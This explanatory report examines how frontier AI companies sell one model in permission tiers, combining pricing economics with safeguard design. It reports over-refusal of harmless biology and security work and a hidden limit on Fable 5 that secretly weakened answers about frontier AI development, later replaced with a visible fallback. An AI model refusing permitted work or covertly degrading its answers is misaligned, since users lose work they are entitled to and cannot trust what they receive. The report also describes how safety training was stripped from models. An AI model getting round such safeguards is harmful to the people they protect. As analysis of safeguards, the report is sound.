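# Selling frontier AI models while restricting their most dangerous functions

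## What is being sold, and what is being held back?

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic put the same underlying model on sale under two names, at the same list price. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale. Anthropic supplied Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through a programme called Project Glasswing, in collaboration with the US government. In Fable 5, Anthropic diverted requests about hacking, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model. In Mythos 5, it lifted the cybersecurity blocks.

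In 2026, more companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, began selling them in two versions. The general version has the most dangerous functions blocked, and the company offers vetted customers a version with fewer blocks. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, does much the same through a programme named Daybreak. This arrangement lets a company earn money from a model it considers too dangerous to sell without restrictions. It is also meant as a safety measure, but choices that help sales can weaken the protection.

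### What the customer buys

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. For their strongest models, Anthropic and OpenAI sell hosted access and withhold the weights, which stay on servers owned by the seller or its cloud partner. Customers send in text and receive the model's answer. They pay by the token, a unit of text a few characters long. At launch, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both cost $10 per million tokens sent in and $50 per million tokens the model produced.

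A seller can offer a model in price tiers, where customers pay different amounts for different quality, speed or volume. It can also offer permission tiers, which determine the functions each customer may use. Companies often mix the two, but Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ almost entirely in permissions, since the model and list price are the same. Anthropic can also set permissions by subject. Its planned biology programme would give selected researchers the model with the biology and chemistry blocks off and the cybersecurity blocks still on.

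Most of the blocked functions are dual-use, meaning that they can serve both protection and attack. Finding a software flaw, for example, is the first step towards either repairing it or exploiting it. In an example from biology, Anthropic asked its models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus, which doctors use to carry gene therapies into the body. Anthropic reports that the models outperformed specialised protein models, although it had not trained them for this task. This skill is useful for designing therapies, but Anthropic worries that it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

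A seller cannot delete a dangerous function without also taking it away from people who have good reasons to want it. Anthropic left the hacking skill that Mythos 5 customers use in the weights behind Fable 5 and put blocks around it. A thief who copied those weights, or a customer who got past the blocks, would have the restricted product.

### Why hosting gives the seller control

The seller of a hosted model can intervene at several points in each request. The customer logs in, so the seller knows which account is asking. The seller's software can inspect the request before the model answers, stop it or send it elsewhere, and inspect any answer the model gives. Anthropic also keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' platforms, partly to catch attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests. If these records show abuse,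 the seller can close the account. If users find a new way around the checks, the seller can change the checks for everyone at once. The seller can also shut off access entirely, as Anthropic did with both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 some time after the launch, before later restoring it.

A developer cannot enforce permission tiers on a copy that somebody else runs. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, note that a host can monitor use, limit its rate, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model, but that a developer loses all these powers over a copy once someone has downloaded it. The new holder can also retrain the model. Toh and Jain cite work by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), for under $200 of computing. That model is now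 old, and doing the same to a frontier model would presumably cost more, though still a tiny fraction of the cost of training one. Permission tiers therefore make little sense for an open-weight model, because any customer with a modest budget can turn the blocked version into the unblocked one.

Hosting a model reduces the danger but doesn't eliminate it. Toh and Jain also cite researchers who removed a closed model's protections using its provider's own retraining service. The provider of a hosted model can at least detect such an attempt and stop it. Toh and Jain acknowledge that open weights have benefits, since they allow private use on one's own machines, adaptation to neglected languages and independent auditing, and reduce dependence on a few suppliers. They argue against open release only for the most capable systems, where the worst harm an altered copy could do would outweigh these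 benefits.

### From staged release to permission tiers

In 2019, OpenAI made the first well-known attempt to hold back a language model by delaying the release of its more powerful versions. It released GPT-2, a text generator, in four sizes over nine months, and used the time for research inside the company and with outside partners (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*). OpenAI wrote in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that a gap between releases leaves time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grow. When it released the largest version that November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It also conceded that motivated groups could build such a model themselves without waiting for a release.

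That result is weak evidence for the method. GPT-2 may have been harmless however quickly it was released, and each stage made another set of weights permanently public, so OpenAI could have done little if evidence of harm had emerged. A leak can also defeat a staged release. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights afterward, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

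When OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, it kept the weights and sold access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. First, selling access would help pay for its research. Second, the models were so large and expensive to run that few customers could have used the weights anyway. Third, a company that hosts a model can respond to misuse, whereas nobody can adjust access to an open-source model that turns out to have harmful applications. The first two reasons would have led an ordinary software company to the same decision, so the GPT-3 case does not show how much safety mattered. Still, OpenAI did impose controls. It began with a private trial, approved customers and uses individually, and reviewed each application before it went live, asking among other things how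 open-ended it was and who its end users were.

Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, turned this practice into a general argument in *Structured Access* (2022). He observes that a model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which people can use. A developer can let people use the tool while keeping the information private. This requires two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from escaping those limits by altering the system or building another like it. Each set is of little value without the other, and cloud hosting makes both much easier to apply.

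Shevlane argues against the alternative, publishing some parts of a system and withholding others, because no amount of disclosure limits people to good uses. Microsoft researchers had once published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to make it produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users could do nothing with it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it. Publishers also cannot take back published information, and recipients pass it on. The small versions of GPT-2 were worse at writing fake news because they were worse at writing in general, so by this standard GPT-2 was never structured access.

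Shevlane already mentioned tiered access for different types of user. He also addressed the objection that the scheme concentrates power in developers who have a commercial interest in selling. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that open release does not share power in the way people assume, because it gives each user freedom to act but no say over what other users do. The point about open release offers critics little unless governments or independent bodies do set the rules, and so far they mostly have not. In September 2026, Toh and Jain still described developers assigning their own tiers, and proposed that public bodies do it instead.

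In 2026, separate permission tiers became a standard way to launch the strongest models. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, only to a limited group of defenders and software infrastructure providers. The same month, OpenAI described its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, whose tiers range from ordinary users who want to harden their own code to organisations that protect many others. Both are verified access programmes, which give customers restricted functions after checks on identity, purpose and security. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed in June. In September, OpenAI prepared to launch its Astra model with the most advanced cybersecurity functions reserved at first for a small group of testers, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

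### How OpenAI defines a dangerous capability

Before a company can hold back dangerous functions, it has to decide which ones are dangerous enough, and the large developers have written safety frameworks for this purpose. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. It addresses only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. For cybersecurity it sets two levels, whose definitions use two technical terms. A hardened system is one that its owners have strengthened against attack, and a zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the defenders do not yet know about.

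| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws | Security controls during development; safeguards against misuse before outside customers get the model; safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use |
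| Critical | With tools, find flaws and develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems, with no human intervention; or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

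High roughly means more of the attacks that already happen, at lower cost, while Critical means threats with no ready precedent. To find out which level a model reaches, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker would try to get past the refusals, and gives it the best available tools. It treats the result as a lower bound on what the model could do. An internal Safety Advisory Group then recommends a decision, and the chief executive or a delegate makes it. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

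A High rating does not forbid a sale, but OpenAI has to argue that its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. The framework lists the kinds of claim that could support this argument. OpenAI can claim that users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, or that monitoring will catch them before they do too much damage. It can also claim "trust-based access", meaning that the people who receive the function will not use it to cause severe harm. This last claim is an early version of the permission tier, a year before the launches of 2026. It allows a company to sell a function it has rated as dangerous, based on who the buyer is.

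The thresholds leave much to OpenAI's judgement. The company rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, at High. On 7 August 2026, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and on 1 September it made Astra the first model to receive that designation. Most of the evidence it published that day came from browser software and one hardened operating system, in which Astra found previously unknown flaws and chained them into working attacks. The definition of Critical refers to "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to judge whether these examples were enough, and if it misjudged, it did so on the side of caution.

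OpenAI's obligations at the Critical level are less settled. In the 2025 text, the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. By 18 August, it had paused part of its training. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published by that date, it wanted an approach that "extends beyond" the framework and said the revision was still to come. Two weeks later, it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, adds a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to customers. Throughout, OpenAI wrote the definition, ran the decisive tests and made the decision. The framework also allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival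 releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

### The seller's problem

Most customers of a frontier model want it for programming, documents and analysis, and they pay for most of what it does. Anthropic's early data on Fable 5 are consistent with this. More than 95% of sessions never triggered a block, and in those sessions the model performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. These are the company's own figures from launch, and they count sessions, so they provide little evidence about the loss to a security firm or biology laboratory that might run into the blocks all day.

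Those are the few customers who need the dangerous functions. Attackers want the same functions, and Anthropic expects people who could profit from cyberattacks to put sustained effort into getting around its safeguards. Sellers often can't tell the two groups apart by the wording of their requests. A hospital's security engineer and an extortionist may both ask for a way into the same kind of server, in nearly the same words, so the seller has to go by who is asking and what they do afterwards.

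A seller will sometimes block harmless requests, which loses sales and leaves open flaws that defenders would have repaired, and sometimes allow harmful ones, which helps attackers. Anthropic chose to err towards blocking when it launched Fable 5. It said that its safeguards were stricter than ideal and would catch harmless requests, and that it accepted this in order to release the model sooner. Customers notice at once when harmless requests are blocked, and they complain to the seller. When a seller blocks too little, much of the damage falls on people who never bought anything from it.

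## Why sell several versions of one model, and why can price alone not keep attackers out?

A company that sells the same model with and without blocks is also using an old commercial technique that economists call versioning. The company sells several versions of one product so that customers who value it differently pay different prices. It normally doesn't need to check who the customers are, because a well-designed price list leads each customer to choose the version meant for them. But a high price for a frontier model's dangerous functions can't ensure that only serious professionals buy them, because it selects the customers who will pay the most, and attackers can be among them.

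### How a price list sorts customers

*Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) gives the standard account. A monopolist knows how tastes vary across the market but cannot tell one buyer from another. It posts a menu of qualities and prices, and anyone can buy anything on it. Buyers differ only in θ (theta), the amount they would pay for one more unit of quality. A buyer who gets quality *q* at price *p* gains θ*q* − *p*.

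The menu works only if each customer would rather buy the version meant for them than buy nothing. Economists call this the participation condition. Each customer must also prefer that version to every other one on the menu, which is the self-selection condition.

Self-selection costs the seller money. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary buyers value each unit of quality at 10, keen buyers value it at 14, and a product of quality *q* costs *q*²/2 to make. A seller who could tell the buyers apart would sell ordinary buyers a quality-10 version for 100 and keen buyers a quality-14 version for 196, the most that each would pay. If buyers could choose either version, keen buyers would take the quality-10 version, which is worth 140 to them and so leaves them 40 ahead. To sell them the quality-14 version, the seller would have to leave them at least 40 ahead on that too, so it could charge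 no more than 156.

The seller can earn more by making the cheap version worse. If it cuts that version to 8 units and the price to 80, its profit on each ordinary buyer falls only from 50 to 48, because the last units cost nearly as much to make as they sold for. But keen buyers would now gain only 32 by choosing the cheap version, so the seller can raise the price of the good one by 8, to 164. With two ordinary buyers for every keen one, 8 units is the most profitable choice. With three keen buyers for every ordinary one, the seller would drop the cheap version and sell only to keen buyers.

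Mussa and Rosen prove that a monopolist almost always gives buyers lower quality than a competitive market would, except for the buyers who value quality most. Customers who buy the cheap version would pay for a better one, but the seller withholds it to protect the price of the expensive version. Customers of a model with blocked functions therefore have a reason to ask whether the blocks are there for safety or for revenue.

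### Deliberately weakened products

In Mussa and Rosen's model, better quality costs more to make. That assumption doesn't fit blocked and unblocked versions that run on the same weights. The blocked version may cost slightly more to serve, because the seller has to run the blocks. Information goods, such as software and databases, are a closer match. They cost a lot to create and very little to copy. Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian popularised the term "versioning" for such goods in the late 1990s. The cheapest way to make a lesser version is often to switch off part of the full one.

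Economists call the result a damaged good, after *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996), which studied manufacturers that damage part of their output to charge different prices. *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) gives the example of a DVD player on which Sharp Electronics hid one of the controls. Sharp could offer two quite different sets of features and still keep the savings of making one machine in large numbers.

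Deneckere and McAfee point out that selling a weakened version of a product can leave some people better off and nobody worse off, even though it looks wasteful. Suppose ten keen customers value the full product at 100 and a weakened one at 50, while ten others value them at 45 and 40. A seller with only the full product would charge 100 and serve the keen customers, for revenue of 1,000. If it adds the weakened product at 40, it has to cut the price of the full one to 90, or the keen customers would switch. Its revenue rises to 1,300, the keen customers save 10 each, and ten more people have a product. Selling the general public a blocked version of a dangerous model offers a similar gain, since the alternative may be no public version at all.

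Selling a weakened version is profitable only if the damage hurts some customers much more than others. In the example above, keen customers lose half the value and the others lose a ninth. McAfee shows that profitability depends on what the weakened product is worth relative to the full one, not on how customers' valuations are distributed. If the weakened version gives every customer the same proportion of the full value, selling it is unprofitable.

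Blocking a model's hacking functions passes this test easily. A firm that drafts contracts loses almost nothing, while a firm that tests networks for weaknesses may lose most of what it wanted to buy. The division between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is therefore close to ideal for charging different prices, yet Anthropic surprisingly gave both the same list price. A seller using the blocks to raise revenue would charge defenders more. Either Anthropic was not using them that way, or it earned the difference in some way that the list price does not show.

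Whether a premium is profitable also depends on which customers want the extra function. Ghili, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Second-degree Price Discrimination*, distinguish what a customer would pay for the basic product from what the same customer would add for the better version. If customers who value the basic product highly also value the upgrade more, the seller can charge a premium to the people with the most to spend. If they value the upgrade less, and everyone agrees which version is better, the seller should offer only the full version. Sellers often do not know which case applies to them, so Ghili and colleagues ran an experiment with an Asian airline. They offered discounts of 30% and 60% on seat selection, sometimes only to passengers who chose early and sometimes to everyone, and tracked how demand shifted. An AI company could run such an experiment on most of its features,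 but it would be reckless to do so with a hacking function, because a discount open to everyone would also attract attackers.

The seller must also choose how many versions to offer. *Complex Menus in Discriminatory Pricing* (Lahr, Niemeyer and Pycia, 2026) describes a classic result that a seller should offer only one version if products differ along a single dimension of quality and both value and cost are proportional to quality. Adding a version with half the quality at slightly under half the price attracts new customers but draws others away from the original, and the two effects roughly cancel. The paper shows that when products differ in two or more attributes, the most profitable menu is instead infinitely long for almost any population of buyers, unless adding versions costs something. Amazon's cloud computing service rented out one type of machine in 2006 and now lists more than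 1,300 in a single region.

An AI company can block cybersecurity, biology and chemistry functions separately, so it has a commercial reason to offer many combinations. However, each new permission tier needs its own safety tests and rules about who qualifies, whereas adding a machine type mostly takes a new line on the price list. This extra work probably keeps the number of permission tiers small.

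### Pricing a language model by its tokens

*Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) applies this theory to AI. The customer in the paper has many possible tasks and attaches a value to doing each one well. Spending more tokens on a task improves the result, but with diminishing returns. The customer can also pay for fine-tuning, which is further training on material the customer chooses and improves the model on all tasks at once. The seller knows none of the customer's values, so its problem is much harder than Mussa and Rosen's, where one number described each buyer.

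The main result is that, under certain assumptions, one number is enough here too. Suppose that doubling the tokens spent on any task multiplies the gain by 2^σ, where σ (sigma) lies between 0 and 1. If *w*ᵢ is the value that the customer attaches to task *i*, the number that sums up the customer is

$$\theta = \left(\int_0^1 w_i^{1/(1-\sigma)}\,di\right)^{1-\sigma}$$

This is a kind of average that gives extra weight to the most valuable tasks. When σ is one half, a customer who values a fraction *n* of all possible tasks at *w* each, and the rest at zero, has θ = *w*√*n*. A law firm that values a quarter of the tasks at 0.8 and a call centre that values all of them at 0.4 both have θ = 0.4. They will choose the same plan from any menu of token budgets, although they do different work.

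The seller can then solve Mussa and Rosen's problem, with the total useful work *Q* that a customer gets from the model in place of quality. Let *F*(θ) be the share of customers whose number is below θ, let *f*(θ) be how densely customers cluster at θ, and let *C*′(*Q*) be the cost of supplying a little more work. The most profitable menu gives each customer the amount at which

$$\theta - \frac{1-F(\theta)}{f(\theta)} = C'(Q)$$

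The left side is what the seller earns by improving the offer to customers at θ. They will pay θ for the improvement, but customers with a higher θ also find the improved offer more attractive, so the seller has to charge them less. Where the left side is negative, the seller doesn't serve the customers at that θ. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, *The Economics of Large Language Models* (2025), the seller turns away customers with θ below one third, sells plain tokens to those between one third and two thirds, and sells both tokens and fine-tuning to those above two thirds.

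In the current version of the theory, the customer commits to a budget and spends it on different kinds of tokens priced at cost. The seller makes its profit on the charge for the budget, so its profit does not depend on how the customer uses the tokens. Bergemann and colleagues prove that no other arrangement would earn more if a customer's overall demand reveals nothing about which tasks they value most. Where this assumption fails, the seller can earn more by controlling which tasks the tokens go to. In the worked case just mentioned, a seller without that control loses around 10% of its profit. So a company could have a commercial reason to sell permissions by task even if no task were dangerous.

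The Toulouse School of Economics (TSE), where Smolin works, compares the theory with actual prices in *How should AI be priced?* (2026). Subscriptions with usage limits look much like the predicted budgets. But Anthropic, Google and OpenAI charge software developers a flat rate per token, which in the theory maximises total value rather than the seller's profit. TSE takes this as a sign that the companies put growth ahead of short-term profit. Strong competition would also push prices towards a flat rate near cost, so the flat rates alone do not show which explanation is right.

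Competition can also limit what a seller charges for a restricted function. Bergemann and colleagues model a leading company competing with open models sold at the cost of producing their tokens. Customers with low demand choose the open model, and those with high demand stay with the leader. The leader has to offer customers in between a good enough deal that they don't split their work between the two. If an open model could do a defender's work, competition would put the same pressure on the premium for the restricted function.

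Other papers have extended the theory. In *Token Is All You Price* (2025), the best menu has soft limits, so the quality of the model's reasoning falls once a customer has used up an allowance. In *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026), customers also differ in how much they value speed. They have no reason to lie about this, because the seller wants to give them the speed they would choose anyway. An attacker does have a reason to lie about purpose, because admitting to a planned attack would mean being refused the function.

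### Adding a buyer who does harm

In all these models, a seller gains from a sale if the payment exceeds the cost of serving the customer. Bergemann and colleagues define the seller's payoff as that difference. A hospital's security team and an extortionist with the same θ are the same customer to the seller. TSE describes providers as unable to see how customers divide their use between tasks, but a company that hosts its model can inspect requests and keep records of them. That gives it the information to treat the two customers differently, but the pricing theory gives it no reason to do so.

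Mussa and Rosen use "externalities" to mean the way a cheap version limits what the seller can charge for a better one. The seller loses that money itself, so it takes the effect into account. But when someone uses a model to break into a company, most of the loss falls on people outside the sale. Let *s* be the share of this harm that the seller bears through lawsuits, lost customers or government penalties. It ranges from 0, where the seller can ignore the harm, to 1, where the seller bears all of it.

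An invented example shows what difference this makes. A thousand ordinary firms each value the general version of a model at 100 and have no use for the restricted function. Fifty defenders also value the general version at 100 and would pay a further 60 for the restricted function. One attacker would pay 500 for the full version, has no interest in the general one, and would cause harm of 20,000. Serving the customers costs nothing. The seller has three options:

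- A: Remove the restricted function and sell only the general version at 100.
- B: Offer an open menu, with the general version at 100 and the full version at 160.
- C: Keep the same prices but check everyone who applies for the full version, at a cost of 20 each. The checks wrongly reject 10% of the defenders, who then buy the general version, and let the attacker through with a probability of 5%.

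| | A: function removed | B: open menu | C: menu with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary firms pay | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Defenders pay | 5,000 | 8,000 | 7,700 |
| Attacker pays, on average | 0 | 160 | 8 |
| Checks cost | 0 | 0 | 1,020 |
| Seller's share of expected harm | 0 | 20,000*s* | 1,000*s* |
| Seller's result | 105,000 | 108,160 − 20,000*s* | 106,688 − 1,000*s* |

The menu in B meets both conditions for the legitimate customers, since none of them pays more than their version is worth to them or would gain by switching. The defenders are indifferent between the two versions, so a real seller would charge them slightly less than 160. The seller captures all the value it creates for the legitimate customers only because defenders value the general version no more than other firms do. If defenders valued it at 120, they would keep 20 each, and the seller would again be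 tempted to make the general version worse for them.

If the seller bore none of the harm, it would choose B, because checks would leave it 1,472 worse off. It would spend 1,020 on the checks and lose 300 in premiums from the five rejected defenders and 152 in expected payments from the attacker. But the checks would also reduce the expected harm by 19,000, so C beats B once *s* exceeds about 7.7%. Most of that threshold comes from the cost of the checks. If they cost 10 per applicant instead of 20, the threshold would fall to about 5.1%. If they still cost 20 but the harm were twice as large, it would fall to about 3.9%.

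At *s* = 5%, just below the threshold, a seller earns 107,160 from B and 106,638 from C, so it picks B and gains 522. That choice leaves people who have no part in the sale with an expected loss of 19,000, which the checks would have cut to 950.

If the seller dropped the checks and raised the price instead, the defenders would leave before the attacker did. Any premium above 60 sends all fifty defenders back to the general version, while the attacker stays until the price of the full version passes 500. At 500, the attacker is the only buyer of the full version, and the seller makes 105,500 − 20,000*s*. This is worse than B for any value of *s*, and worse than removing the function once *s* exceeds 2.5%. At 501, nobody buys the full version, so the result is the same as removing the function.

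This result depends on the attacker being willing to pay more than the defenders. An ordinary price can keep out casual attackers, such as a bored teenager who would pay only 130 for a full version priced at 160, but not a gang that expects a large ransom. Real defenders also differ in what they can pay, and a rising price would first exclude the poorest, such as volunteers who maintain free software that thousands of companies use. A deposit that customers forfeit if they misuse the function would do better, since it costs an honest customer little. But the seller would have to detect the misuse, so it could no longer rely on price alone.

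With larger harms, the seller has to choose between checking applicants and removing the function. If it bears all the harm, removal beats C once the harm exceeds 33,760. At that threshold, the expected harm from a 5% chance of admitting the attacker equals the 1,688 that the seller gains from serving the defenders. The threshold roughly doubles if the checks let the attacker through half as often. The number of attackers also matters. With five attackers who would each cause harm of 20,000, removal is better once *s* exceeds about a third. Attackers sometimes get past the blocks on the general version, but this affects the choice less because the seller offers that version under both A and C.

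A seller that bears only part of the harm will keep selling the function when it should remove it. With *s* at 10%, it removes the function only when the harm exceeds 337,600. Between 33,760 and 337,600, selling to vetted customers is more profitable than removing the function, even though, on the example's numbers, everyone else would lose more than the seller gains.

The example also leaves out the benefit to other people when a defender repairs a flaw in shared software. Everyone who uses the software is safer, but the seller earns nothing from that. If each defender with the full version brought other people benefits worth 200, society would do better with C than with removal until the harm reached 213,760. Removing a function can therefore also be too cautious, and a seller who considers only revenue would miss this.

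### What makes the seller bear more of the harm

Legal liability makes a seller pay directly for damage, but probably for only a small part of it. Victims may never learn that the attacker used a particular model. If they do, they may still have to show that the seller was careless and that this led to their loss, while the seller can argue that a criminal chose to carry out the attack. The damage may also be spread across many victims in several countries, few of whom lose enough to sue. A host's records can make the link between the model and the attack easier to prove, so a company that monitors its customers well may also be collecting evidence for future claims against it.

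The example uses the same *s* for B and C, but a court would probably hold a seller that vetted its customers less liable than one that sold to anybody. This strengthens the case for vetting over open sale. If vetting freed the seller from all liability, however, C would always earn it 106,688, more than removal would, no matter how large the harm. The seller would then have little reason to make its checks better than the law required.

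Liability gives a company even less incentive to prevent very large harms, because it cannot pay out more than it has. Damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, the scale that OpenAI calls severe, might bankrupt the company before it had paid in full. The share of the harm that it bears would then shrink as the harm grew.

Loss of reputation can be a stronger incentive, because the general version brings in far more money than the restricted function. If an attack became public and 16 of the ordinary firms cancelled, about 1.5% of the seller's legitimate customers, the checks would be worth their cost even without lawsuits. But customers respond to the attacks they hear about, and they may blame the wrong company or the whole industry. A minor attack that makes headlines could cost the seller more than a serious one that nobody traces to its model.

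A government can threaten the seller's entire revenue, and the export controls of June 2026 gave sellers of frontier models a reason to take that threat seriously. If the figures in the example cover a year, a one-month ban on all sales after an attack would cost the seller about 9,000 under B. Under C, the expected cost would be about 450, because the attacker would rarely get in. The threat of such a ban would make the seller check its customers even if it expected no lawsuits or loss of reputation.

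But the cost of a ban depends on the seller's earnings, which may have little to do with the harm an attack does. The threat of a ban can therefore be too weak for a small company with a very dangerous model, and too strong for a large company with a mildly dangerous one. In the example, a seller that expected to lose more than about 1.7 times the harm would remove the function. Defenders would then lose it too, even though the seller's gain from checked access (1,688) is greater than the expected harm (1,000).

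## How can one model be made into products with different permissions?

A seller that wants only defenders to have a model's hacking functions must be able to allow a function for one customer and block it for another. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this with two kinds of safeguard. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and they add safeguard classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and can stop the main model from responding. A seller can switch off a classifier for a single account, but removing a trained refusal usually means training the model further, because the refusal is part of the model's weights.

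### What happens to a request

Fable 5's classifiers first check whether a request falls into a restricted area. If it doesn't, Fable 5 answers, though a classifier can still intervene if a harmless-looking question leads to a harmful reply. At launch, blocked requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic described as its next most capable model, and users received a notice of the switch. Anthropic calls this switch a fallback.

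The launch classifiers covered three areas. In cybersecurity, they blocked the writing of exploits and other stages of an attack, such as scouting a target and moving between machines inside a network. In biology and chemistry, they blocked much more than the classifiers on earlier models, which had covered only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. The launch classifiers also blocked requests that looked like distillation, in which someone trains another model on Fable 5's answers to copy its abilities.

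Falling back to a weaker model is more useful to customers than a refusal, because a biology student, for example, still gets an answer from a strong model. But the fallback is safe only if the weaker model can't do the dangerous task. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests it receives. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the version released in November 2026, most Claude applications switch models automatically, but customers who connect their own software have to set this up.

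Fable 5 also had a restriction that Anthropic meant to apply without notifying users. According to the system card, a long safety report published with the model, in a narrow set of cases Anthropic would alter requests and steer the model away from helping develop frontier AI. Researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Within 48 hours, Anthropic replaced the hidden limit with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8, according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

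Customers had good reason to object to secretly weakened answers, since they may take such an answer for the best the model can do and build on it. If they see a notice, they can rephrase the request, use another product or apply for more access. But attackers can also use notices to learn what is blocked, so Anthropic probably gave up a little protection to keep its customers' trust.

### Why few blocked sessions can mean many blocked professionals

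Fallbacks occur in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions on average, but the rate could be much higher for some users. Suppose that 2,000 of every 100,000 sessions belong to security and biology professionals, and that the classifiers trigger in 80% of those sessions but only 3% of the rest. They would block 1,600 of the professionals' sessions and 2,940 of everyone else's, or about 4.5% of the total, so the seller could still truthfully say "under 5%". If the professionals took their work elsewhere, the average would fall to 3%.

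False alarms are also more likely to interrupt longer sessions. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand, it will interrupt about 2% of sessions with 20 requests and 18% of sessions with 200. This matters for Fable 5 because Anthropic sells it for long, complex jobs, such as programming tasks that run all day.

Anthropic's own statements suggest that biologists had an experience similar to the one in the example. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biological questions that triggered a fallback "sometimes comically" broad. Even after the August changes, Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development.

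The evidence for security work is less precise. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates from frontier models, not just Anthropic's. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said that staff at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code, could not use frontier models while responding to a break-in. A weaker fallback model is a poor substitute for a defender in that position, because the attacker may be using a stronger one.

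### Where to put the boundary

Classifiers block so many harmless requests partly because attackers are rare. Suppose that 100 requests in a million come from attackers, and that a classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It blocks 99 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests, so roughly 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless. If the seller relaxes the classifier until it flags only 0.1% of harmless requests, and it then catches 90% of attacks, it lets through about 9,000 more harmless requests and nine more attacks. Whether the seller should relax it depends on what those nine attackers could do. In biology, where a single success might kill a great many people, blocking the 9,000 harmless requests could do less harm than answering the nine attackers.

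Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company drew this boundary for cybersecurity. The classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities. They also block a range of requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

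The margin gives the company room for error. The classifier will still block a harmful request if it rates the request as somewhat safer than it is. A user who finds a small gap in the blocks may get answers only to requests in the margin, which are unlikely to help an attacker. A narrower margin would mean fewer complaints, but would make a small gap more likely to lead to something dangerous.

### Three ways to loosen a restriction

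A seller can switch off the classifiers for a customer it has vetted, as OpenAI does in Daybreak Blue, the basic tier of its programme for defenders. The seller can also switch them off in one field only, as Anthropic did with the cybersecurity blocks for its Glasswing partners. Or the seller can train a variant of the model that itself refuses fewer requests. OpenAI sells such variants in Daybreak Red, a more tightly restricted tier.

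OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, which describes an earlier generation of these tiers, gives examples of what each step changes. A user asks for a working demonstration of a flaw that is already public. With default access, either a classifier flags the conversation or the model declines and offers defensive help. With trusted access, the same model builds the demonstration. When the user then asks to try it on a live system, that model declines, and only the permissive variant, GPT-5.5-Cyber, complies.

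OpenAI later measured the difference on a larger set of requests in an internal test, reported in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026). The test measured how often its models respond to advanced requests, including requests to chain several exploits together, get past login checks and gain higher privileges on a machine.

| Version | What OpenAI changed | Requests completed |
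|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general access | Nothing | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Removed the safeguards that screen requests | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Trained a variant of the previous model to be more permissive | 57.3% |
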